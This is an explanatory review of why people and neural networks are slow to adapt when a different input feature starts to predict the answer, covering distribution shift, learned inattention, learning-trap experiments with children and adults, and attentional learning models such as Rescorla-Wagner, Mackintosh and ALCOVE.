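# Failure of trained models to adapt when a relevant input feature shifts

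## What happens when a feature stops predicting

People and machine-learning systems both learn to classify things by finding the properties that predict the right answer. If a different property later starts to predict the answer, a learner with long practice may adapt late or never. Psychologists have studied this failure in people for decades. Machine-learning researchers also see it in neural networks, which are programs that compute an answer from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights.

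In an invented example, a learner sees pictures of insects one at a time, sorts each as good or bad, and is then told the right answer. The insects differ in wing shape (round or pointed), antennae (long or short) and body pattern (striped or spotted), and every combination is equally common. For the first 200 trials, insects with round wings are good, those with pointed wings are bad, and nothing else matters. From trial 201, with no announcement, insects with long antennae are good and those with short antennae are bad. Wing shape no longer predicts the answer, so a learner who keeps sorting by it gets half the insects wrong.

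The closest real experiment is in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), though it has no such switch. In it, 207 people and 207 small networks sorted "good" and "bad" bugs that differed in these same three properties. One property gave the right answer for six of the eight possible bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

A *feature* is any property of the input, such as wing shape, that a learner can use to predict the answer. The change at trial 201 is a *relevance shift* because a different feature predicts the answer afterward. A relevance shift can also occur when the same feature starts to predict a different answer, such as when pointed wings begin to indicate a good insect.

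### Persistence and learned inattention

*Persistence* is continued reliance on a feature after it has stopped predicting the answer. In the insect example, the score immediately falls from near 100% to about 50%, and every mistake is evidence against the wing rule. *Learned inattention* is learning slowly or not at all about a feature because earlier experience taught the learner to ignore it. In the example, this feature is the antennae, which were irrelevant for 200 trials.

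A learner can stop relying on a feature that no longer predicts the answer and still overlook the one that now does. Someone might give up on wings within a dozen trials, then try body pattern and leave the antennae, which now matter, for last. Ohio State University's *Young kids avoid one learning trap that often snares adults* (2022) describes an experiment in which something similar happened. Adults and young children sorted imaginary creatures with seven features, and halfway through, a body part that had never mattered began to determine the answer. The adults were slower than the children to notice this and fell back on features that had been of some use before.

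Learned inattention can also persist when the learner makes no errors. In a variant of the example, wings still predict perfectly after trial 200, but the antennae begin to match them, so every round-winged insect now has long antennae and every pointed-winged one has short antennae. A learner who looks only at wings is always right and has no reason to look anywhere else. This becomes a problem later, for example when a picture hides the wings. *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* reports experiments of this kind. Participants received a rule that always worked and were not told that there might be another, so anyone who found the alternative did so by exploring. Rubruck and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who had learned that colour was irrelevant went through hundreds of trials without realising that it had become fully predictive.

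When a learner ignores a feature, this is only weak evidence that it has learned to ignore it, because it may have been predicting well without the feature and had no errors to learn from. A stricter test would change the task so that the feature is necessary, then check whether the learner picks it up more slowly than a comparable feature it had not previously ignored.

### Which changes make a rule wrong

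*Distribution shift* is the general term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets. It covers several quite different events. Write X for the input and Y for the answer. The probability of meeting a particular insect with a particular label is then

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X)

that is, the chance of the label given the insect, times how often such an insect turns up. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on models that estimate what students know, distinguishes three cases. In *covariate shift* P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. In *label shift* the proportion of each answer, P(Y), changes, while the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. In *concept drift*, also known as concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not.

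If round-winged insects suddenly become nine times as common as pointed-winged ones, that is a covariate shift, and the wing rule still gives the right answer for every insect. The rule also stays correct during a run of bad insects, as long as wing shape fully determines the label. (If wings were right only 80% of the time, a large change in the proportion of bad insects would change P(Y|X) and could alter the best guess for a given wing shape.) The original example is a pure concept shift. Each kind of insect turns up as often as before, but half of them now have the opposite label. The knowledge-tracing paper describes this as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

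Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, restate an earlier bound on a model's error on new data. That error is at most the sum of the model's error on the old data, a measure of how far the inputs have moved, and the average disagreement between the old and new labels. For a model that has learned the wing rule perfectly, the old error is zero, the inputs have not moved, and the labels disagree on half the insects. The bound is therefore one half, which is the wing rule's actual error on the new data.

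Covariate shift can still hurt performance in practice, because a model may have learned a rule that works only for the inputs it saw. The new data may also contain inputs that never occurred before. Chen and Xia point out that the old P(Y|X) is undefined for such inputs, so nobody can say whether the relation has changed there. They propose comparing the labels of new inputs with those of similar old ones. Participants in the Ohio State experiment faced new-looking creatures as well as a new rule, because the body part that became decisive after the switch had previously been the same in both kinds of creature.

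The error-free variant of the insect example is only a covariate shift. Some combinations, such as round wings with short antennae, stop appearing, and the rest keep their labels. The antennae are now informative, even though the wing rule is still correct.

How often P(Y|X) changes depends on the kind of data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in computer vision are mostly changes in the input, because people label the same object the same way in different pictures. In tabular data, P(Y|X) often changes because the table omits a variable that affects the outcome. For this reason, a model that predicts income from a person's recorded details may fail in another region. Most research on adaptation has dealt with changes in the input.

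### Fixed weights, continued training and prompts

Whether a network can recover from a relevance shift depends on what in it can still change.

If its makers freeze the insect network's weights at trial 200, it will keep sorting by wings however many mistakes it makes. It persists because training has stopped, so its persistence is no evidence about how well it learns. This kind of persistence is common. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe AI agents as built on models whose weights change rarely, if at all, after deployment. Each update needs training equipment, risks damaging existing skills and requires new safety checks.

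With continued training, mistakes do change the weights, usually through *gradient descent*. The network makes a prediction, compares it with the right answer, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it does the same for the next example, many times over. In the simplest network, with one weight per feature and no layers in between, each step is

change in weight = learning rate × (answer − prediction) × feature value

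where the answer is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the prediction is a probability, and each feature has the value +1 or −1. The learning rate is a small number that the designer chooses. A large error moves the weights a good deal, and a zero error leaves them where they are.

In the insect example, this formula raises the weight on wings from zero to about 4 in 200 trials, while the other two weights stay near zero. This assumes a learning rate of 0.3, the value at which Rubruck and colleagues' own (larger) networks best matched people. After the switch, every insect whose wings and antennae point to different answers produces a large error, which lowers the weight on wings and raises the weight on antennae by the same amount. The weight on antennae becomes the larger one after eight or nine such mistakes, which takes fewer than twenty trials on average, so learning from error does not by itself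 make a network rely on the old feature for long. In the error-free variant, the errors are already tiny, so after another 200 trials the weight on antennae has reached only about 0.6, against 4.6 for wings.

Networks with internal layers can be much slower to recover. Rubruck and colleagues argue that this is because a feature those layers have discarded produces only weak corrections.

Large language models can also adapt through the *prompt*, the text that the model receives before it answers. The weights stay fixed, but the prompt might include the last fifty insects with their correct labels, and the model can in principle work out from them that antennae now matter. It loses what it worked out once that text is gone, unless another program stores it. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds memory software for agents, tested this kind of storage on simulated banking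 requests. After each failed task, the agent received the correct solution and wrote a short rule that it could look up later. With the model Claude Sonnet 5, the agent's success rate rose from about 25% to 40%. The bank's policies did not change during the test, so the agent was filling gaps in its knowledge and did not have to abandon a rule that used to work.

A model may fail to use new information even when it is in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models had trouble using new meanings defined in the prompt, even when their internal activity encoded those meanings. The best commercial reasoning models they tested in early 2026 also could not reliably use new patterns given in the prompt.

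### Forgetting and attention

Persistence is easy to confuse with a better-known problem of networks that train on changing data, and the two are opposites. In *catastrophic forgetting*, training on new data destroys old skills. The insect network would suffer from it if, having learned to use antennae, it could no longer sort by wings when the original rule came back. With persistence the old habit survives when it ought to give way. (*Loss of plasticity* is different again: after long training on changing data, a network gets worse at learning anything new, whatever the feature.)

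In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) argue that methods which protect old weights to prevent forgetting may also preserve a network's reliance on a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. The argument is plausible, but their experiment gives it little support. They trained image classifiers on eight groups of pictures and then on four new groups, two of which had a small magenta square in the corner of every picture. The square was a distraction to classifiers with the earlier training, which did better when the experimenters blacked it out; under one method, accuracy was 68% without the square and 60% with it. The square also appeared only in the second stage, so these classifiers had no old shortcut to carry over.

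The word "attention" also causes confusion. In psychology, *selective attention* means giving some features more weight than others. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* describes a tradeoff between the efficiency of a narrow focus and the flexibility of a broad one. *The role of selective attention in implicit learning* warns that even in psychology, researchers too often leave the term undefined. It treats attention as an effect of making a feature relevant to the task, to avoid using it as an unexplained cause.

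The attention layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, calculate for each input how much information each position in a text should take from the other positions. This is separate from whether the network has learned to use a particular feature. A transformer whose attention layers work correctly can still neglect a feature that matters, and the networks in the bug experiment, which had no attention layers, often failed to learn the exceptions.

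### People and networks

Rubruck and colleagues note that brains do not learn by gradient descent, yet people also have great difficulty recovering a feature they have learned to ignore. The resemblance is suggestive, but people and networks get their evidence differently. Eye-tracking in the Ohio State experiment showed that adults looked at almost nothing else once they had found the decisive feature. This can lead a person into a *learning trap*, a wrong belief that lasts because it keeps the learner from seeing the evidence against it. The insect network, by contrast, receives the values of wings, antennae and body pattern on every trial, so if it fails to use the antennae, the reason must lie in what happens to that information after it arrives. A person might also fail at that later stage, or might only have stopped looking. Similar scores after a relevance shift could therefore have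 one shared cause or two unrelated ones.

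## Experiments on people whose relevant feature changes

### Reversals, shifts and card sorting

Psychologists first studied relevance shifts with simple cards and shapes, using several kinds of change that the insect example can illustrate. In a *reversal*, wing shape still decides but the answers swap. In an *intradimensional shift*, the experimenter brings in new insects with, say, notched or smooth wings, and wing shape still decides. In an *extradimensional shift* the insects are also new, but another feature decides, such as the antennae. ("Dimension" is the psychologists' term for a feature that can take several values.)

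Adults usually take longer to learn an extradimensional shift than an intradimensional one. Both shifts use new pictures, so people cannot reuse old answers. The difference suggests that they carry over a habit of attending to wings, as well as a memory of which wings were good. Adults also tend to learn a reversal faster than a shift to another feature, but that comparison is harder to interpret when the pictures stay the same. The old wing rule is always wrong after a reversal but still right half the time after a switch to antennae, and these chance successes may keep people using it.

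The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which clinicians use to look for damage to the frontal lobes, changes the relevant feature several times. Each card shows one to four symbols of a single colour and shape. The person places it under one of four key cards and hears only whether that was right. After ten right answers in a row, the examiner changes the sorting rule without saying so, for example from colour to shape. People who keep sorting by colour are making *perseverative errors*, which tend to be common in people with frontal damage.

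A person who makes a perseverative error, such as still sorting by colour after the rule changes to shape, may be unable to stop using colour (persistence) or may have learned to ignore shape (learned inattention). An experimenter can separate the two by replacing one of the features when the rule changes. If a new feature replaces colour, the person can no longer sort by colour, so slow learning about shape points to learned inattention. If colour stays and a new feature replaces shape as the basis for the new rule, the person has never learned to ignore that feature, so slow learning points to persistence.

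Recovery can also be slow because a learner explores too much. *Comparing rapid rule-learning strategies in humans and monkeys* attributes the monkeys' slower learning to both perseverative errors and random exploration. Even when using the right rule, the monkeys sometimes tried other objects.

### Unannounced changes in category learning

In more recent experiments, people learn to sort pictures into categories while an eye tracker records which features they look at. Blanco and Sloutsky (2019), in *Predicting Learned Inattention from Attentional Selectivity and Optimization*, describe an influential 2010 experiment by Hoffman and Rehder that used pictures with three features. One group did classification, in which they saw all three features and predicted the category. The other group did *feature inference*, in which they saw the category and two of the features and predicted the third.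 At first, only feature 1 separated the two categories. Both groups then learned two new categories that differed only in feature 2, and finally had to tell categories apart by feature 3.

Whenever the relevant feature changed, classification learners had more trouble than inference learners. Learned inattention could explain this, but inference learners might have to predict any of the features, so they may have known more about features 2 and 3 when the change came. The gaze data are stronger evidence of learned inattention. Classification learners were much less likely to look at the newly relevant feature than they had been at the start of the experiment, before they had learned anything about it. Each phase also brought new categories, so they had no old answers to unlearn.

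Blanco and Sloutsky's own experiment, on which the Ohio State work with children is based, tested 38 undergraduates. The students sorted creatures with seven features into two categories, Flurps and Jalets. One feature, such as the tail, always predicted the category. Five others each predicted it 80% of the time, and the last, such as a button on the neck, was the same on every creature. After 30 training trials and a test, the tail and the button swapped roles without warning. The tail was now the same on every creature, and the button came in two new forms that perfectly predicted the category. The students then completed another 30 training trials and a second test.

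Training accuracy fell from 92% before the switch to 77% after it. The tests included hybrids, which had the decisive feature of one category and the other features of the opposite category, to show which features participants were using. Participants classified 88% of these hybrids by the decisive feature before the switch, but only 37% after it. Fewer than a quarter mainly used the new decisive feature.

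The gaze record shows that participants struggled because they had learned to ignore the irrelevant feature, and hardly at all because they persisted with the old decisive one. Before the switch, they spent under 3% of their looking time on the irrelevant feature. After it, they quickly stopped looking at the old decisive feature and turned to the five fairly reliable ones. They looked at the new decisive feature no more in the last ten training trials than in the first ten.

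The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because no comparison group encountered the newly decisive feature without first seeing it when it was irrelevant. The initial instructions described every other feature but not this one, which may have steered people away from it. People could also classify quite well using only the other five features.

Blanco and Sloutsky tried to find out what made some participants more vulnerable than others. For each trial they calculated the entropy of a person's gaze,

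S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time spent looking at feature i. Entropy is highest when someone looks at all seven features equally and zero when they look at only one. Among the half of participants with the narrower gaze, those who had narrowed it during training were less likely to use the new feature later. People whose gaze was narrow from the beginning did not show high levels of learned inattention. Blanco and Sloutsky conclude that people must first consider a feature and then learn to ignore it. This is an interesting idea, but it rests on about 19 people in each half. It also fits awkwardly with the gaze data, since the irrelevant feature got only 3.6% of looking time even in the first ten trials, when an even spread would have given it 14%.

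Adults can do much better when they need the new feature to succeed. Yim and Yoon (2024), in *Is focusing enough in category learning?*, asked 52 adults to predict typhoons from pictures of a pond surrounded by six animals and plants, one of which gave the answer. Once a participant got at least 15 out of 16 predictions right, a different animal or plant gave the answer, without warning. Of the 46 people who learned the first rule, 43 also learned the second. In the condition where two features changed from each picture to the next, participants took an average of 43 trials to learn the first rule and 46 to learn the second. In the condition where four features changed, they took an average of 61 and 42.

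Nearly everyone in Yim and Yoon's experiment recovered after the switch. Practice with the task may have hidden some of the difficulty of switching, and no group started with the second rule for comparison. Participants could not rely on five other useful features, and they had more than 30 trials to find the newly relevant feature. Learned inattention in adults may therefore last mainly when people can do the task well enough without the feature they are ignoring.

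### Children and adults

If adults miss a change because they have narrowed their attention, people who attend more broadly should miss it less often. Best, Yim and Sloutsky (2013) tested infants and adults in *The cost of selective attention in category learning*. As Yim and Yoon summarise the results, both groups learned the first category, but only the adults came to focus on the relevant feature, and only they struggled when a different feature became relevant. Infants cannot follow instructions or name a category, so researchers have to use where infants look to infer what they have learned, which makes a direct comparison with adults difficult.

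The Flurp and Jalet task allows a closer comparison. In the study that Ohio State University described, Blanco, Turner and Sloutsky gave it to 30 children aged 4 and 5 and to 38 adults. The children noticed the switch sooner than the adults did. They had taken longer to learn which feature was decisive and had kept looking at all the others, including the irrelevant one. The task and the number of adults match the 2019 experiment, so the two publications may describe the same adults and should probably not count as independent evidence about them.

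Children can also notice more than adults when no rule changes. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017), in *Costs of Selective Attention*, asked 34 children aged 4 and 5 and 35 adults to detect changes in shapes after a cue told them to watch some of the shapes. The adults were better at detecting changes in the cued shapes, and the children were better with the uncued ones. In a second experiment, children remembered more task-irrelevant information from a visual search than adults did.

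*Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* found no such advantage. In two experiments, 47 children aged 8 to 10 and 39 adults followed an instructed rule about the position of a patch of squares, while the patch's colour also came to predict the answer. By the last blocks before the experimenters gave a hint, 28% of the adults were using colour. The reported figure for children is also about 28%, or 13 out of 47, although the counts for the separate experiments add up to 15. With either count, the children's rate was very similar to the adults'. The combined sample had a 79% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference but only a 45% chance of detecting a smaller one, so a modest advantage for children remains possible.

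The two sets of results are compatible, but together they limit what anyone can claim about children in general. Age may be one reason the results differ. *The Development of Selective Attention in Children's Emotion Reasoning* estimates that, among children who had learned its categories well, the use of selective attention rose by about 6 percentage points a year between the ages of 5 and 8. Many children aged 8 to 10 may therefore already attend more like adults. But age is only a rough guide, because *Development of selective attention in category learning* reports that some young children can also attend selectively.

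The tasks also differed. Flurps and Jalets had features in different places, so people who looked around could happen to see the decisive one. In the colour task, everyone had to look at the coloured patch to judge its position, and looking around offered little extra information. Participants also had to work out that colour was useful and then give up a rule that already worked, neither of which is necessary for noticing an uncued shape.

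### Learning traps from selective feedback

In the experiments so far, people could learn the right answer whatever they chose, or already had a rule that worked. Outside the laboratory, people often find out only about the options they take. Someone who avoids a certain kind of restaurant gets no evidence that the food there is good. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) showed that selective attention and this kind of feedback can together produce a learning trap that persists even after long experience.

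Their task has become standard. In the version Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) used in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, participants play beekeepers who see cartoon bees one at a time and choose whether to approach or avoid each one. Approaching a safe bee earns one point, approaching a dangerous bee loses three, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. The bees vary in legs, wings and body pattern. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as two legs and a dotted body, so three quarters of the bees are safe.

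A participant stung by a two-legged dotted bee might conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous and avoid them from then on. The participant would then never learn that half of these bees have striped bodies and are safe. Avoiding them makes sense for someone who looks only at legs, because each safe bee earns one point and each dangerous bee loses three, so approaching every two-legged bee would lose an average of one point per bee. For every 16 bees, the one-feature rule earns eight points and the correct rule earns twelve. The participant therefore misses a third of the available reward without ever making an obvious mistake.

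Liu and colleagues gave this task to 456 adults. Some received feedback after every choice, while others received it only after approaching a bee. The experimenters also varied the order of the first 24 bees. The misleading order left out one type of safe bee for the first 18 trials, during which a single feature perfectly separated safe from dangerous bees. The helpful order showed every type of safe bee before the first dangerous one. After 96 learning trials, a test of 16 trials without feedback gave these results:

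| Feedback | Early order | Correct two-feature rule | One-feature rule | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every choice | Random | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| After every choice | Misleading | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| After every choice | Helpful | 84% | 4% | 13% |
| Only after approaching | Random | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Only after approaching | Misleading | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Only after approaching | Helpful | 54% | 29% | 17% |

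When people got feedback after every choice, few used a one-feature rule, even when the early bees were misleading. When they got feedback only after approaching a bee, the misleading order doubled the share who used such a rule. The helpful order did not reliably reduce that share. It did so in a repeat of the experiment with more abstract pictures, but it still did not help more people find the correct rule.

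Narrow attention seems to contribute to the trap. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Relationship Between Selective Attention and the Formation of Learning Traps*, found that people who ended up with a one-feature rule were already choosing differently in the first two blocks of 16 trials from those who ended up with a two-feature rule. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* reports two experiments with 324 participants in total. Eye tracking confirmed that trapped people mostly looked at a single feature. Changing how visually striking the features were also changed how many people fell into the trap, which is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation between gaze and choices.

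Attending to more features is not enough to find the right rule. In the 2025 experiment, some people's choices fitted neither a one-feature nor a two-feature rule. A model fitted to those choices indicated that they spread their attention about as broadly as the people who found the correct rule. But they had trouble learning which combinations were dangerous. When feedback came only after approaching, they earned about 85 points on average, compared with 98 for people in the trap and 123 for those with the correct rule.

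Researchers have had limited success in preventing the trap. Rich and Gureckis tried making individual bees more distinctive, adding chance to the outcomes and hiding some features, but none of these changes reduced it. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment where it helped to change the payoffs so that most bees caused a small loss and the rare type brought a large gain. In another study from the same research group, frequent comparisons between a person's earnings and the best possible total also helped.

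### Missing feedback and ignored input

A learner can keep a false rule because they never get evidence against it, or because they get the evidence and do not use it. *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023) added a relevance shift to the bee task, and its results help to separate these causes. The first experiment had 214 adults. After 64 trials, the dangerous combination changed without warning, for example from two legs and single wings to two legs and double wings. Another 96 trials followed.

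Two people, Anna and Ben, might both be in a trap when the relevant feature changes. Anna avoids all two-legged bees and approaches all six-legged ones. Every six-legged bee is still safe after the change, so she keeps earning points and sees nothing that contradicts her rule. Ben avoids single-winged bees and approaches double-winged ones, half of which now sting him.

Among the participants who got feedback only after approaching, 21 were in Anna's position. None of them noticed the change, and 19 were still using the same one-feature rule at the end. Of those in Ben's position, 67% noticed, about the same as the 69% among people who had known the full rule.

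Whether people detected the change depended mostly on whether their choices gave them evidence of it. Anna would get no sign of it even if she carefully studied every feature of every bee, because none of the bees she approaches behaves differently. Ben is likely to notice the change, although his attention is just as narrow as hers. Lee and colleagues suggest that learned inattention may explain why people miss the change, but it does not explain this difference between Anna and Ben.

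A second experiment supports this reading. Lee and colleagues warned another 102 people that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning greatly helped those who had already learned the full rule. Of the people in Anna's position, only one noticed the change, and 93% kept to a one-feature rule. To benefit from the warning, they would have had to risk approaching bees they believed were dangerous.

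Missing feedback does not fully explain the results of these experiments. Most people in Ben's position had evidence from the stings that their old rule was wrong, and they gave it up, but they never learned the new one. They may have kept neglecting the second feature, or they may have been slower learners to begin with, which could also be why they fell into the trap. Lee and colleagues leave the reason open.

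The adults who sorted Flurps and Jalets are a clearer case of ignored input. They were given the right answer after every training trial, and the decisive feature was visible, yet they rarely looked at it. People may take in only part of the feedback they get, even when it is complete. *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback during category learning* (Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair, 2021) analysed eye-tracking data from six category-learning datasets. People looked selectively even while the feedback was on the screen, and they increasingly skipped the feedback as the experiments went on. They studied the picture more after a mistake, so someone whose rule mostly works has fewer occasions to look again.

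A neural network trained on labelled examples receives the right answer every time, whatever it predicted, so a trap like Anna's cannot explain why the network fails to adapt.

### Broad attention, exploration or weaker memory

Young children may cope better with change because they attend to more features, because they explore more by trying options that adults would avoid, or because their weaker memory makes them hold on to a rule less firmly. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) provides the best test of exploration, using a simpler version of the bee task. Participants chose whether to put blocks on a machine. The blocks were spotted or striped, in black or white. Participants lost two stickers or stars when they used a block with one particular combination, such as white stripes, and earned one when they used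 any other block.

In the first study, 10% of 42 adults identified the correct rule after 16 trials, while 69% settled on a one-feature rule. A later study compared 45 adults with 64 children aged 4 to 7 under the same conditions. The odds of learning the correct rule instead of a one-feature rule were about ten times as high for 4- and 5-year-olds as for adults, and about three times as high for 6- and 7-year-olds as for adults.

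Liquin and Gopnik also asked participants to guess what each of the first four blocks would do. They found no evidence that children and adults guessed differently, but the two groups acted differently on their guesses. When adults expected to lose by putting a block on the machine, they did so only about 6% of the time. Children of 6 and 7 did so 29% of the time, as did children of 4 and 5 76% of the time, most of whom could say correctly that a bad block would lose them stickers. Once the analysis accounted for how many blocks each person had tried, age made no detectable difference to which rule they learned.

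In the last study, the experimenters decided which blocks participants saw tested. Half of them saw all four types, as a typical young child would have done, and the other half saw only three, as a cautious adult would have done. Among those who saw all four, 59% of children and 43% of adults gave answers that fitted the correct rule. Among those who saw three, only 16% of children and 6% of adults did. (The evidence from three types fits both the correct rule and a simpler one, so people in this group had no way to know which was right.)

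This is strong evidence that exploration explains much of the children's advantage in this task. Children still did slightly better than adults when both had the same evidence. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the study was too small to rule it out. Exploring also reduced the children's rewards. In the earlier comparison, the youngest children finished with an average of 8.8 stickers, while adults finished with 11.2 stars. The children also showed no reliable advantage when they had to apply the rule to blocks of a new colour.

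Exploration and broad attention are hard to separate, because looking at an extra feature is a way of exploring. *Exploration, Distributed Attention, and Development of Category Learning* tested whether young children look around because they cannot filter out distractions. The experiments, with 201 participants (adults and children aged 4 to 6), removed the competition from distracting features. The children still gathered more information than they needed, even after identifying the features that mattered. A wish to explore may therefore be one reason their attention is so broad.

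The evidence about memory is less clear. In *Consequences of mature cognitive control systems*, Turner, Sloutsky and colleagues (2023) modelled the choices and gaze of adults and children aged 4 and 5. They attribute the children's resistance to learning traps both to poorer *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, and to greater interest in the features themselves. Ohio State University's *Kids' brains are built for distraction* describes a further proposal by Sloutsky's team that immature working memory drives early exploration, which would make memory and exploration parts of the same explanation. The team tested this proposal by overloading adults' working memory during a decision task.

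Working memory is also closely tied to attention. In a separate study, Plebanek and Sloutsky found that the ability to filter out irrelevant information predicted working-memory capacity in adults, 7-year-olds and 4-year-olds. A child with a low memory score may therefore also filter poorly, so simply comparing age groups cannot show whether low memory or poor filtering helps after the relevant feature changes.

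Some results suggest that weak memory is not a sufficient explanation. In the colour task, children scored far lower than adults on a test of working memory (6.3 correct answers against 10.7 in the first experiment, and 4.6 against 8.7 in the second), but they were no more likely to discover the new strategy. *Children exhibit superior memory for attended but outdated information compared to adults* reports that children were better than adults at remembering things they had attended to but no longer needed.

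Exploration is the best-supported explanation for the age difference in learning traps, because most of that difference disappeared when Liquin and Gopnik controlled the evidence that people received. The rule in their task never changed, however, so the result does not explain why young children noticed the switch in the Flurp and Jalet task. A comparable test for that task would make adults and children look at every feature for the same length of time after the switch. If the adults still learned more slowly, differences in where they looked could not be the whole reason.

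## Psychological models of learned attention

After a relevance shift, two people could look at the newly relevant feature for equally long and still learn about it at different speeds. To explain such differences, psychologists build models of what a learner stores and how each trial changes it. In some of these models, people learn to ignore a feature, while in others they neglect it only because they have had no reason to learn about it.

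### Learning from a shared error

Most of this work starts from a rule for animal conditioning that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Each cue, such as a light or a tone, has an associative strength V, a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome. The learner's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes as follows:

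change in V = learning rate × (outcome − sum of V over the cues present)

The outcome equals 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. (In the full rule, the learning rate also depends on how noticeable the cue is, but it does not change with experience.) The formula is almost the same as the one for the simplest insect network, except that the network converts its sum into a probability. In both, all the cues share one error, so if one cue already predicts the outcome, no error remains to drive learning about the others.

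The rule's best-known success is explaining *blocking*, which Leon Kamin described in 1969. A learner first finds that cue A predicts an outcome, then sees A and B together, followed by the same outcome. Later tests show that the learner has formed only a weak link between B and the outcome.

With a learning rate of 0.2, 20 trials with A alone raise V(A) to about 0.99. When B is then added, the two cues split the remaining error of about 0.01, so V(B) never gets above 0.006. If the learner sees A and B together from the start, both strengths approach 0.5. The error-free variant of the insect example works in much the same way, with wings as A and antennae as B. Machine-learning researchers call the counterpart in neural networks gradient starvation.

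According to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, blocking does not impair later learning about B. B's associative strength is close to zero, as it would be for any new cue. If B later predicts something that A does not, the prediction error returns, and the learner should learn about B at the normal speed.

### Learning to ignore a cue

Nicholas Mackintosh proposed a different explanation in 1975. In his theory each cue has its own error and its own level of attention, α:

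change in V(B) = α(B) × learning rate × (outcome − V(B))

Attention to B rises if B predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls if it does no better. When B first appears alongside A, the error in B's prediction is large, so the learner begins to learn about B. But A is already the better predictor, so attention to B soon drops and learning about it stops. *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) restates the theory as a set of small experts, one per cue. Each predicts the outcome alone, and attention goes to the experts that predict it well.

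Both accounts predict blocking, so observing it does not show which is correct. Their predictions differ when B later becomes useful. If people have learned to ignore B, they should then learn about it more slowly.

Mackintosh and a colleague reported slower learning of this kind in rats in 1971. In 2000, Kruschke and a colleague tested 40 students, who diagnosed imaginary patients from lists of symptoms and were told the right answer after each case. At first, symptom A always meant disease 1. Then A appeared together with symptom B, and the pair still meant disease 1. When B was later shown with a control symptom, 59% of answers were the control symptom's disease and only 15% were disease 1, which confirmed that blocking had occurred.

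In the next phase, symptoms A, B and C together meant disease 2, and D, E and F together meant disease 4. The students already knew A and D, but C, E and F were new. B and E had the same opportunity to become linked to a new disease, so Rescorla and Wagner's rule gives them equal strengths. When the experimenters then showed B together with either E or F, students chose disease 4 in 58% of cases and disease 2 in 23%. They had learned both diseases equally well, diagnosing each full set of symptoms correctly 72.5% of the time, but they had relied less on B than on E or F.

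The preference might have arisen because B was familiar and E was new, so a second experiment, with 56 students, included a control symptom that had appeared as often as B but without any diagnosis. Students still preferred the control symptom's disease, by 55% to 24%. Critics also pointed out that B's old link with disease 1 might interfere with learning or remembering its new one. Another team then designed a task in which interference and reduced attention would produce opposite results, and the outcome supported reduced attention.

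Eye movements fit this explanation too. Mutter, Holder and colleagues cite studies in which people spent less time looking at blocked cues, and shorter looking times correlated with slower learning of new associations.

The evidence is mixed. *Blocking and Associability Change* (2013) reported that rats solved a problem that depended on a blocked cue more readily than one that depended on the cue that had blocked it. Further experiments suggested that this difference was due to the amount of earlier exposure to each cue. A fair test therefore has to match exposure as well as usefulness, which the second diagnosis experiment tried to do.

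The diagnosis experiments also did not test whether people are slow to learn about a blocked cue when they have no other cue to use. C predicted disease 2 as well as B did, so the results show only that people neglect a blocked cue when they have an alternative. The experimenters expected a symptom shown alone to get full attention, whatever its history. The adults who sorted Flurps and Jalets also had alternatives to the feature they overlooked.

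Kruschke argues that learning to ignore cues speeds up new learning and protects what a person already knows. In his example, people first learn that symptoms I and P mean one disease, and later that I and Q mean another. If they shift their attention from I to Q in the second case, they avoid the wrong diagnosis and keep the old link between I and the first disease. This would explain why they later choose the first disease when they see I alone, although I has appeared equally often with both diseases, and the second when they see P and Q together. Kruschke also reports simulations in which networks evolved under pressure only to learn quickly, and the best ones could rapidly shift attention between cues. But ignoring a cue becomes a disadvantage when that cue begins to matter.

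### How ALCOVE learns what to ignore

Mackintosh's theory assigns attention to individual cues, but relevance shifts usually involve whole features, such as wing shape, which can be round or pointed. Kruschke's ALCOVE model (1992), now a standard reference point, learns how much attention to give each feature.

ALCOVE stores every training example it has met. To classify an insect, it first calculates how similar the insect is to each stored example j:

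sⱼ = exp(−c × Σᵢ αᵢ |xᵢ − hⱼᵢ|)

Here xᵢ is the insect's value on feature i, hⱼᵢ is the stored example's value on that feature, and αᵢ is the attention to the feature. The constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as the differences grow. Each stored example also has a weight wⱼ for how strongly it supports an answer. If good is +1 and bad is −1, a one-output version of the model produces

output = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

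Suppose c is 6, each feature has the values 0 and 1, and each feature gets one third of the attention. Two insects that differ only in antennae then have a similarity of about 0.14. If training moves all the attention to wings, their similarity rises to 1, while insects with different wings have a similarity of only about 0.002. Anything the model learns about one round-winged insect now applies to all of them, so it learns the wing rule quickly, but it can no longer distinguish long antennae from short ones.

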